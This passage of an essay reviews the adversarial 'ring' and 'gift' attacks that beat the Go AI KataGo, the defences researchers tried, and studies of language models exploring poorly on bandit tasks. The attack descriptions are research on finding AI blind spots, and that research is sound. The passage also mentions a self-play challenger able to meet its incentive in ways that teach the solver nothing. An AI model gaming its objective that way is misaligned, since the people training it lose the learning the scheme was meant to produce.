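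This adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet it plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90 per cent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

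### How the repairs fared

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games started from positions in which such an attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first of these two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

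| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
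| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. But no defence withstood every newly trained attacker. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

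*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more promising result from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The network cut the original adversary's average success from 70 to 24 per cent. But the test used an existing attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that fixed attacks are relatively easy to stop. An undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

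### Was it a competency trap?

Part of the explanation is a gap in the data. In self-play, both sides play the same way, so if neither builds rings, the network rarely has to evaluate one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that facing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. Adding a few ring positions to the data stopped the original adversary, which supports this explanation.

But the gap can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against an attacker, and it still failed against slight variations of the ring that people find trivial. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports Wu's theory that the network learned a way to count a group's empty neighbouring points that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. The transformer also failed, so the problem isn't limited to convolutional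 networks, although the mixed network's result suggests that design makes some difference.

The failure resembles a competency trap because KataGo became excellent at the positions its own play produced, and it kept producing them. But in a competency trap, a learner compares two methods early and rejects the better one because it lacks skill with that method. KataGo hardly ever made that comparison in training. Its failure is closer to that of the overconfident worker described earlier, whose own results kept confirming a mistaken belief.

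The rules of Go are known, so an ideal Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best move without learning anything from experience. KataGo has a perfect simulator of its world, and the ring attack follows from rules it already has. Yet *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack's website, shows positions in which KataGo missed the right move even with a billion visits. Its search relies on the network to select which continuations to examine, so a blind spot in the network also limits what the search will find. This casts doubt on the hope that a protector could discover hazards by simulation.

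More search helped KataGo, but it took about 2,400 times as much to cut the original attacker's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent. Training a separate opponent exposed the problem much more effectively. People had used KataGo since 2019 without exploiting this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. A protector could likewise train opponents to defeat it in simulation, preferably starting their training from different points. The gift attack came from an attacker whose training began with an early, half-trained version of the ring adversary, although another attacker with the same start rediscovered the ring attack.

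Finding attacks would probably take most of the computing power. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The opponent also needs the right incentives. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a scheme in which a challenger sets tasks and a solver attempts them. The challenger does best when the solver rarely succeeds but does not always fail. According to the paper, a sufficiently intelligent challenger can achieve this in ways that teach the solver nothing useful, so greater capability could stop learning. The paper recommends limiting self-play and tying the tasks firmly to the real world.

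### Language models that settle too early

Language models acquire most of their knowledge before they encounter a particular task, so they need to explore without retraining. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tests whether they can by describing a bandit problem to a model in words, letting it choose an arm, adding the result to its input and asking again. The model's weights never change, so any exploration has to come from how it uses the record in its input.

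*Failing to Explore* (2026) tested language models on a wider range of interactive tasks, each with a limited number of attempts. Simple programs that explored first and then exploited their findings did better than the models on every task, at every limit tested. In one task, models searched for the highest point of a hidden landscape by asking for the height of one place at a time. They often committed early to a local peak and spent most of their remaining attempts near it.

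For example, suppose a landscape 100 units wide contains a low hill 40 units wide and a high one 10 units wide. A searcher that tries random places and climbs the first hill it finds will choose the low one 80 per cent of the time. Ten evenly spaced attempts are certain to touch both hills. An ideal Bayesian agent with a sensible prior over landscapes would spread out its early attempts similarly, as long as it had enough attempts left to use what it found.

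In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) identify one reason models settle early. They gave the arms of a bandit problem meaningful names, which are irrelevant to its mathematics. Informative names made the models explore less. This improved their results when the names matched the rewards, and made them much worse when the names were misleading. The wording of a prompt can therefore change how much a model explores even though the underlying problem is the same.

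Relying on names can be rational, since they are often informative. An ideal Bayesian agent would treat a name as part of its prior and update on the results. Suppose one arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and the names make the agent 20 to 1 confident in the wrong one. Each failure of the favoured arm divides those odds by 1.5, and each success multiplies them by 1.5. The agent comes to favour the better arm after seeing eight more failures than successes, which takes 40 trials on average. A protector built from a language model would have read a great deal about "proven" and "experimental" defences, and the test is whether it would change its mind as readily as the Bayesian agent.

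Systems can learn to explore through training. *Can large language models explore in-context?* cites several experiments in which transformers trained on records of reinforcement learning agents or expert demonstrations on related tasks learned to explore. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents that explored optimally in controlled environments. Such training covers families of tasks that someone chose in advance, a limitation Lehman and colleagues emphasize.

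It is less clear whether greater capability alone has reduced the problem. *Failing to Explore* found that models capable of reasoning still often explored badly, but its close study of the hidden landscape used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A more knowledgeable model should be better at guessing which arm a name points to, but it may also rely more on its guesses. More knowledge also does not remove the older difficulties with curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which examines what language-model agents would need to explore through prediction, still counts the noisy television among these difficulties.

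Another approach, used in *APEX* (2026), is to have a separate bandit algorithm, rather than the language model, choose which milestone the agent should pursue next. By default, the algorithm uses Thompson sampling, drawing a score for each milestone from a normal distribution centred on its average reward. The distribution's spread depends on how much past rewards have varied and shrinks with more attempts.

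If a milestone has failed on all three attempts, its rewards have not varied, so this formula scores it zero and ranks it below any milestone with a positive score. A milestone that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing its first three attempts. *APEX* also offers an upper confidence bound, which would eventually select the neglected milestone again.
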